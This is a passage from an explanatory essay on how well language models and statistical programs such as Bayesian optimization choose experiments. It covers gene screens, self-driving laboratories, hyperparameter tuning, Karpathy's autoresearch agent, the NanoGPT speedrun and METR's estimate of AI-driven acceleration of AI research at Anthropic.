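| Qwen 2 7B | 27.8 | 30.0 |

Random choice found 30.3 genes. Claude's background knowledge therefore added about 23 more, and the true results added none. Qwen did no better than chance with either kind of result.

The true results did contain useful information. A simple linear model using the upper confidence bound and numerical descriptions of the genes taken from Llama beat random choice on all five data sets. Gupta and colleagues also say that Gaussian processes consistently outperformed the language models, but their figures are less clear, since the Gaussian process found about 148 relevant genes in one data set and fewer than random choice in the other four.

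This is strong evidence about three models and one way of prompting them, but weaker evidence about language models in general, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024 and the other two are small. Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?*, which covers 800 replicated experiments on microscope images of treated cells. They compared an agent that revised its hypotheses after each round with a baseline that relied only on the model's prior knowledge. Access to the experimental results increased discoveries by 53.4%.

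So language models can use experimental results in some settings, and newer ones may well be better at it. All the studies in this section predate the strongest models of December 2026, which could do better still.

### Letting another program do the learning

A language model's knowledge can be useful even if the model is bad at learning from results, because a different program can do the learning. Gupta and colleagues tried a simple form of this, in which the language model names five promising genes and the program tests the untested genes most similar to each. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the best version of this method found an average of 90.7 relevant genes. When they replaced the model's five suggestions with random ones, the average fell to 48.1.

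The linear method found 84.2 in the same comparison without language model suggestions. It also won on two of three data sets of molecular properties. The researchers expected language models to help less there, because the number of possible molecules is vast and the models probably know little about any particular one.

A language model can pass knowledge to a surrogate model in several ways. *Unleashing LLMs in Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes LLAMBO, which asks a language model for good starting points, and CAKE, which uses one to construct the kernel. A well-chosen kernel could be especially valuable in a short campaign, which may produce too few results to determine the right length scale, as in the earlier example with two mixtures.

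Ramos, Michtavy and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Optimization of Catalysis with In-Context Learning*, go further and use a language model as the surrogate model. Given descriptions of past experiments, the model predicts the result of an untried one, with an estimate of uncertainty. Nobody has to train it for the task or choose numerical features.

*Can we automate scientific reasoning in closed-loop experiments using large language models?* tests a hybrid called BORA on two problems: a ten-variable search for mixtures that produce hydrogen under light, and a seven-variable simulated game of pétanque. BORA beat plain Bayesian optimization, mainly in the early stages, when hypotheses from the language model guided the search. The chemists' lead also came early. The pétanque result is less likely to come from memorized answers, though general knowledge of physics would still help the model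 choose a throw.

Useful background knowledge can also come from sources other than text. *Practical Bayesian Optimization for Scientific Discovery* (Chaudhry, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) uses models of proteins, DNA, RNA and small molecules. Such a model turns each candidate into an embedding, a list of numbers that captures some of what the model has learned about it. A surrogate model can then learn from a few results which regions of the space of embeddings are promising.

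Across 61 tasks built from existing experimental data, small neural networks consistently beat Gaussian processes as surrogate models. They worked best with Thompson sampling, which draws one plausible version of the surrogate model at random and tests the candidate that looks best under it. Neural networks combined with embeddings also beat a language model that predicted results from examples in its prompt. The programs found more of the best candidates when the same number of experiments was split into smaller batches, which suggests that they benefited from seeing results before choosing again.

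Features from general language models seem less dependable. According to MacKnight and colleagues, *A Sober Look at LLMs for Material Discovery* (Kristiadi, Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues, 2024) showed that these features help with molecules particularly when the model has had further training in chemistry.

### Drawing up the search space

*La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, developed mainly at the University of Toronto, that uses language models to set up and supervise Bayesian optimization. A person describes the goal in ordinary language, one language model writes a program for the series of experiments, and another follows its progress and can change the plan. Standard Bayesian optimization still chooses most of the experiments.

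In one simulated campaign, Óptima searched for porous crystals that could separate xenon from krypton. It described each crystal by three building choices, which gave 2,800 combinations, but only 420 could be assembled. After the first campaign, the system identified this description as the problem. It replaced the three variables with a list of combinations that fit together and kept the earlier successes as data.

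This is a clear case of a machine changing a search space that wasn't working, much as the plastics team did when they dropped seven variables. But the score for the best crystal rose only from 0.487 to 0.502. The score was based on the shape of the pores, and nobody made the crystals or measured how well they separated the gases.

Another simulated campaign searched for molecules to use in lasers. Óptima used catalogs of molecular fragments to work out how the pieces join, which had previously required an expert to write a dedicated program. The molecules it built matched all 1,129 in a reference set. The search started with 360 of the 462,672 possible combinations. After 16 results, Óptima added fragments similar to the best ones so far, which expanded the search space to 2,592 combinations. The operator controlled the budget and when the space could grow.

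Möller and colleagues also compared eight language models on the same 1,728 reactions as the chemists' game. Each model set up campaigns of 60 experiments, and Bayesian optimization then chose the reactions. All three campaigns set up by GPT-5.4 reached a yield of 100%, while those set up by DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 73%. The variables were fixed, so the other setup choices, such as how to configure the optimizer, can affect the result considerably. But each average covers at most three campaigns, and the team had developed the system with GPT-5.4.

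In these campaigns, people still supplied the fragments, building blocks or reaction options. Óptima could reorganize them, but none of the campaigns tested whether it would detect that an important variable was missing, as humidity was in the perovskite study.

### Running campaigns in real laboratories

Óptima also ran two campaigns with physical equipment. The goal of the first was a mixture of ethanol and a detergent that would form droplets with a contact angle within 1° of 65° on a surface. The contact angle shows how far a droplet spreads. The campaign had only two variables, and the system chose two starting mixtures with help from the literature.

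Óptima wrote a program that recorded every failed experiment as an angle of 180°, an extremely bad result. One proposed mixture failed because it needed more ethanol than the equipment could supply. The false score then steered the next eight suggestions towards mixtures with little ethanol, even though mixtures with more gave better results. Two later measurements failed near the best results so far, and the program gave them the same false score.

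After reviewing the data, Óptima recognized that a failed measurement should count as missing. It proposed a new campaign that kept the 18 valid results, and the operator approved. But a person found that the camera had failed because a light had moved slightly, which Óptima couldn't have seen without access to the images.

After 27 attempts, the best angle had fallen from 71.4° to 68.1°. The operator allowed one more experiment, and Óptima chose the maximum amount of ethanol with the detergent level that had worked best so far. This gave 67.8°, still outside the target range. Óptima concluded that these two ingredients probably couldn't reach 65° and recommended changing them. This conclusion seems sensible, but nobody tested it. The campaign is therefore better evidence that a language model can repair a faulty campaign than that it can reach a target in few experiments.

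In the second campaign, Óptima optimized a light-driven reaction that adds a group of carbon and fluorine atoms to a molecule. People supplied a search space with seven variables. The operator's table allowed any lamp brightness from 0 to 100%, but the system detected that the lamp had only five brightness settings and adjusted the search space to match.

In Óptima's campaign, the best yield rose from 30.0% among the six starting experiments to 58.8% over 23 valid experiments. An earlier Bayesian optimization campaign, directed by people on the same reaction and equipment, reached 70.9% in 50 experiments, and had reached 63.9% by the time it had spent as much on materials as Óptima's did. Óptima's campaign cost 13% less in total, even with about $110 in language model fees, and used less than half the starting material.

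Óptima's yield was lower partly because, for most of the campaign, it was optimizing for material and energy savings as well as yield. Only the last three experiments aimed at yield alone. One campaign on each side is too few to tell which was better at choosing experiments, but the comparison does show that a language model can take over much of the specialist work of setting up and supervising a campaign while Bayesian optimization does most of the learning.

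In *Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment*, Yeow, Xiao and colleagues report a test at the University of Liverpool that gave the language model more control over the experiments. The task was to find mixtures that produce hydrogen under light, with 25 variables and 160 experiments. According to the summary by Möller and colleagues, a team of experts explored more varied mixtures and found a catalyst that was more active on average than those from two separate language model runs. The language model kept to a narrow group of mixtures and made reasoning errors that only people caught.

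But the experts spent 34.7 person-hours thinking about their 160 experiments, while the language model needed about one hour and ran experiments at twice the rate. A laboratory might accept a somewhat worse catalyst in return for that speed if its experiments are easy to run, but if each one takes a week's work, the experts' better choices would probably justify the extra hours of thinking.

### Recall and learning in the same search

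Background knowledge and learning from new results can both contribute to a search, and a large study of gene screens shows roughly how much each adds. In *Biology-in-the-loop*, Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network called AssayFormer on 1,349 past experiments in which researchers had disrupted many genes and recorded which ones mattered. Its training rewarded it for using new results to choose the next genes. In their full method, a language model picks 100 genes in each of the first three rounds, and AssayFormer picks the genes in the next seven.

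On 20 test screens, this method found 27.7% of the relevant genes after testing about 5% of the candidates. It beat standalone language models, AssayFormer alone and methods that start from scratch on each screen. The screens date from after 2021, so AssayFormer was not trained on them, but the language model's training text could have discussed them.

In one example, AssayFormer was used without the language model. It had tested 300 genes, 24 of them relevant, and had to choose the next 100. Its choices included seven relevant genes when the researchers hid the results from it and 11 when it could use them. A random 100 would have contained about one, so most of the gain came from past screens, but the new results added a useful amount. Edwards and colleagues present this as a representative case, though it is only one round of one screen.

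Current evidence therefore suggests that language models contribute more by recalling what they already know than by learning from few trials. Their knowledge is often valuable at the start of a campaign, but a statistical program, or a network trained for the purpose, has usually made better use of the results. The work of Wainrib and colleagues is a reason not to assume this limit is permanent.

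Recall by language models is still relevant to the dispute about automation, because good background knowledge helps a laboratory whether it comes from a person or a machine. If language models can supply more of that knowledge, fewer campaigns will need an expert to prepare them. The models will probably help least where little has been published, and there a machine would have to learn more from new experiments.

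## Whether the result carries over to AI research

Many forecasts about AI depend on automating a single field, AI research itself. For example, Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation from recent progress implies superintelligence within a year. A program that finds an alloy in forty trials is relevant to such forecasts only because part of AI research resembles the search for an alloy.

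### Tuning a training run

Before developers train a neural network, they choose settings called hyperparameters, such as the number of layers and the learning rate, which controls how much each batch of data changes the network. Each training run is one experiment, and its result is a single number, such as the error on data the network has not seen. Most hyperparameters are numbers within known ranges, so tuning them has the same form as the enzyme test.

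A contest at NeurIPS 2020, a machine learning conference, tested how well programs could tune the settings of machine learning models. Turner, Eriksson and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning*. Sixty-five teams submitted programs, which worked without human help on 60 problems that the teams had never seen. Each problem combined a type of model, a data set and a measure of error. A program had 128 trials per problem, in 16 rounds of eight. The organizers hid the names of the settings and gave programs only their types and ranges.

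A score of 0 meant doing no better than a single random guess, and 100 meant finding the best known settings every time. Random search scored 75.8 with its 128 trials, and Huawei's winning program scored 93.5. Sixty-one of the 65 teams beat random search, and all of the top 20 used a surrogate model. Random search would have needed about 15,500 trials to match the winner, roughly 121 times the 128 it was given.

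That is about twenty times the median for self-driving laboratories. Part of the difference comes from the high target, which favors the program. Standard Bayesian optimization packages with default settings had factors of about 4 to 22. A simple mixture of two of them, each choosing half of the trials, had a factor of 94.

The contest is strong evidence that programs can tune models with far fewer trials than random search needs. But people had supplied every search space, including which settings to vary on a logarithmic scale. When the organizers repeated the contest with the names of the settings visible, some teams did much better by starting from values that had worked on similar problems. The trials also took little computation, because the models were small enough to train on ordinary processors, and the limit of 128 trials was a rule of the contest.

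Turner and colleagues also cite a survey of papers from two leading conferences in 2019 and 2020. At least 80% of the papers involved tuning, but only 6% or 7% used anything more sophisticated than manual tuning, grid search or random search. Researchers may have been slow to adopt a useful tool, or tuning may have been too small a part of their work for the tool to matter much.

### An agent that edits the code

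In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published the results of a system he called autoresearch. He gave an AI agent the code that trains a small language model and let it change almost anything in that code. After each change, the agent trained the model for up to five minutes. It kept the change if the error fell and otherwise went back to the previous version.

Fortune (2026) quotes Karpathy as the source for the claim that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Together they made a larger, but still fairly small, model train 11% faster. *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (gu-log, 2026) reports that the time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The result is impressive because Karpathy had already tuned the code carefully by hand.

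It doesn't show that machines can learn from few experiments, though, because only one experiment in 35 led to an improvement. A chemist who ran one experiment a week would need more than 13 years to run 700.

The agent was free to invent new designs, but much of what it kept was ordinary tuning. Garry's List reproduces a chart from Karpathy's code repository that shows 15 improvements from 83 experiments. Most of the improvements labeled on the chart changed the value of an existing setting, such as halving the batch size or doubling one of the learning rates. This matters because, as *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) points out, agents that only adjust numbers within a fixed design would offer little beyond the classical tools.

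Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) compared the two directly in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*. They extracted 14 settings automatically from Karpathy's training code, but the ranges were chosen by hand. Each method ran three times, with 24 hours of training time on one graphics processor, divided into five-minute trials. The table gives the average of the runs' best errors, in bits per byte of unseen text, where lower is better.

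| Method | What it could change | Best error |
|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's starting settings | Nothing | 0.991 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, choosing settings | 14 settings | 0.9904 |
| Random choice | 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, editing code | Any of the training code | 0.9814 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, editing code | Any of the training code | 0.9770 |
| Best classical method | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
| Hybrid with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 |

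The best classical method was the tree-structured Parzen estimator, a relative of Bayesian optimization that models good and bad settings separately. It beat Claude's code editing by 0.0002, but repeated runs of either method typically differed by about ten times that much, so the two effectively tied. With about 300 trials each, a statistical program with no knowledge of neural networks did as well as an agent that was trained on a great deal of text about them and could rewrite the code.

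Two other methods, both based on the Qwen model, ran out of memory in 48% and 61% of their trials, compared with 56% for random choice and 11% for the classical method. Their prompts included the earlier failures, but they seem to have learned little from them, much like the language models in the gene experiments that did as well with shuffled results as with true ones. Claude failed in just 5% of trials when it edited code, which may mean that stronger models learn more from failures. But an agent can also avoid failures by making only small changes to code that already works. When Qwen chose settings directly, it failed in 1% of trials but hardly improved on the starting point.

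In the hybrid, a classical optimizer kept track of the search, and the language model could replace its proposal in 30% of the trials. In one case, the model chose a pattern of attention (the part of the network that relates words to one another) that used less memory, and rounded the batch sizes to powers of two, which suit the hardware. The optimizer had no advance information about either benefit. Giving the language model more control didn't help. When Qwen made 80% of the choices, the error was 0.9902, close to its starting value.

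### When the options are ideas

Fourteen settings are few enough for a statistical method to search well. But much of AI research consists of finding a new way to train a network or arrange its parts, and there the options are programs, which people can't list in advance. A Gaussian process also needs a kernel, which measures how similar two options are, and there is no obvious kernel for ideas written as programs. Similarity is hard to judge from a program's text, because changing one character can ruin the program and a complete rewrite may leave its behavior unchanged.

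A language model can suggest ideas without a kernel because its training data describes so many ideas. Davidson argues that it would have less to draw on for a technique that nobody has written about. The model then needs either research taste to judge which ideas are worth testing or enough computing power to test most of them.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, shows how far trying most ideas can go. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes letting two agents work for two weeks on a version of the contest that counts training steps. The agents made about 10,000 runs, using 14,000 hours of graphics processor time, and cut the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, a real improvement but only 2%.

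Newer models do much better. In a later comparison by Prime Intellect, Fable 5 reduced the number of steps from 3,290 to 2,726 in under nine days, closing 82% of the gap to the human record of 2,600.

People need many trials in this contest too. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, considers the speedrun useful evidence because it resembles real AI research and has a public history of human progress. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold speedup. The Decoder reports METR's very uncertain estimate that each 1% gain took about 16 hours of human work, most of it on ideas that failed. A 33-fold speedup equals about 350 successive gains of 1%, which would take about 5,600 hours at that rate. If expert researchers spend most of their time on failures, a machine could match them even if its judgment about which ideas to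 try were far from perfect.

Trials are also hard to count because the public record leaves out most failures. METR (2026) warns that reports of AI's contributions to such problems are biased towards successes and difficult to compare with human effort.

### From small runs to large ones

AI researchers have an advantage over most chemists because they can make an experiment thousands of times cheaper by training a smaller model on less data. But a company wants to know what will work in its largest model, and it can afford to train very few models of that size, so it has to predict the results of large runs from small ones.

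Such predictions can go wrong even when every small run is accurate. Suppose method A's avoidable error is C^(−0.10) and method B's is 1.1 × C^(−0.12), where C is computing power relative to a small test run. In the test run, where C is 1, method B's error is 10% higher. The two errors are equal when C is about 117, and when C is 10,000, method B's error is 8.5% lower. An agent that keeps only what helps in a five-minute run would discard method B.

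A more careful researcher would compare the methods at several sizes. With ten times the computing power, method B's disadvantage shrinks from 10% to 5%, which suggests that it may eventually become the better method. But this comparison requires larger runs and precise measurements, and the conclusion assumes that the trend will continue. In Bayesian optimization, size becomes another variable, and the program has to predict results at large sizes, where it has almost no data. A scaling law such as Chinchilla's can serve as the prior if it holds for the new method.

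Some techniques that improve large models show no benefit in small ones. One researcher interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2, so a laboratory that tested it only on the smaller models might have abandoned it.

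Karpathy's 20 changes carried over when he doubled the number of layers from 12 to 24. This is encouraging, but both models were tiny by current standards. 4o4-ai, summarizing METR's note on the speedrun, makes a similar point about that contest, whose model has 124 million parameters, while today's leading AI systems may have more than 100 billion.

### What researchers expected

In March 2024, Forethought interviewed five current or former employees of leading AI companies. It asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee, with the same skills but thinking 30 times as fast. This would give the company 900 times as much labor, while its computing power would grow no faster than before.

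Most of the researchers thought the time and computing power needed for experiments would then be the main constraint. They disagreed about how much more the company could learn from the experiments it could run.

| Researcher | Speedup from better-designed experiments | Speedup from using smaller experiments where possible | Overall pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 5% | 3 years' progress in 2 |
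| 2 | Less than from removing all bugs (1.5 to 2 times) | More than from removing all bugs | 5 years' progress in 18 months |
| 3 | 2 to 4 times | 10 times | 60 years' progress in 3 |
| 4 | 2 to 5 times | "Massively speeds things up" | 3 years' progress in under 4 months |
| 5 | 10% to 15% | 15% to 20% | 3 years' progress in 1 |

One researcher argued that people are already good at choosing experiments and that noise in the results limits how much better they could get. Another thought that a few experiments are far more valuable than the rest, so a company that chose better could run more of the valuable ones. Both could be right about different kinds of work, since tuning may leave little room for improvement while a well-chosen test of a new idea could save months.

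Five people from the interviewers' own networks can't settle the question, and they were guessing about a situation none of them had seen. Still, even the most optimistic expected 900 times the labor to make progress only about 20 times faster. They evidently didn't believe more thinking could fully replace experiments.

Another researcher pointed out that robotics, protein folding and fusion all need data from the physical world, which would arrive very slowly compared with the thinking available. The best use of that thinking might therefore be to build laboratories that produce results faster. Success in self-driving laboratories is directly relevant to at least those fields.

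### Progress at Anthropic

For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's main estimate of the speedup as a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

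The finding seriously challenges the view that AI can't speed up research much until it learns as people do. Current models still have the weaknesses that Patel and Sutskever describe, yet they appear to be speeding up AI research. But METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although Anthropic's researchers reported "signs of life". So people may still be supplying much of the judgment about what to try.

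METR's estimate doesn't show that AI learns more from each experiment, because it measures progress per month. Progress would also double if AI wrote code so quickly that researchers could run twice as many experiments, even if they learned no more from each. *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written article on the website Barlark, quotes Anthropic staff who describe something like this. One says that people can now "spam 10 ideas" and see what works, and another is limited by ideas and computing power but no longer by code. These are only a few secondhand remarks, but they suggest that researchers are running more experiments rather than fewer.

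In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR gives AI too much of the credit. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but the computing power that a company uses for experiments is a separate matter. Tadepalli uses a model in which

progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

where L is research labor, human or AI, and C is the computing power for experiments. If AI doubles the labor and C stays fixed, progress speeds up by 46%. If the company doubles C as well, progress doubles. Labor then accounts for 55% of the gain, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

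This calculation assumes that Anthropic expanded its experiments in step with its labor. METR didn't measure this, but it is plausible for a company that could afford it. The exponents are also uncertain. The formula implies that 900 times the labor would make progress 42 times as fast if computing power stayed fixed, which is about twice the highest estimate in Forethought's interviews. If the researchers interviewed were right, experiments matter even more than the formula suggests, at least when labor is that abundant.

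METR has also tested the effect of newer models on a fixed task. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with help from either Opus 4.6 or Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. This is a useful measure of the human time a better model saves, but people could have saved the same time by running just as many trials and spending less effort on each. (AI's recent proofs in mathematics don't help much with this question either, because they come from a field where trials are cheap.)

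A better test would limit the number of training runs instead of the hours, and compare the improvements that agents and people find within, say, twenty runs. The result would matter most for full-scale training, where even a rich company can't try 700 variations. For smaller experiments, Anthropic has had less reason to limit the number of runs. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. A company that can keep buying computing power can make up for learning little from each run by doing more of them.
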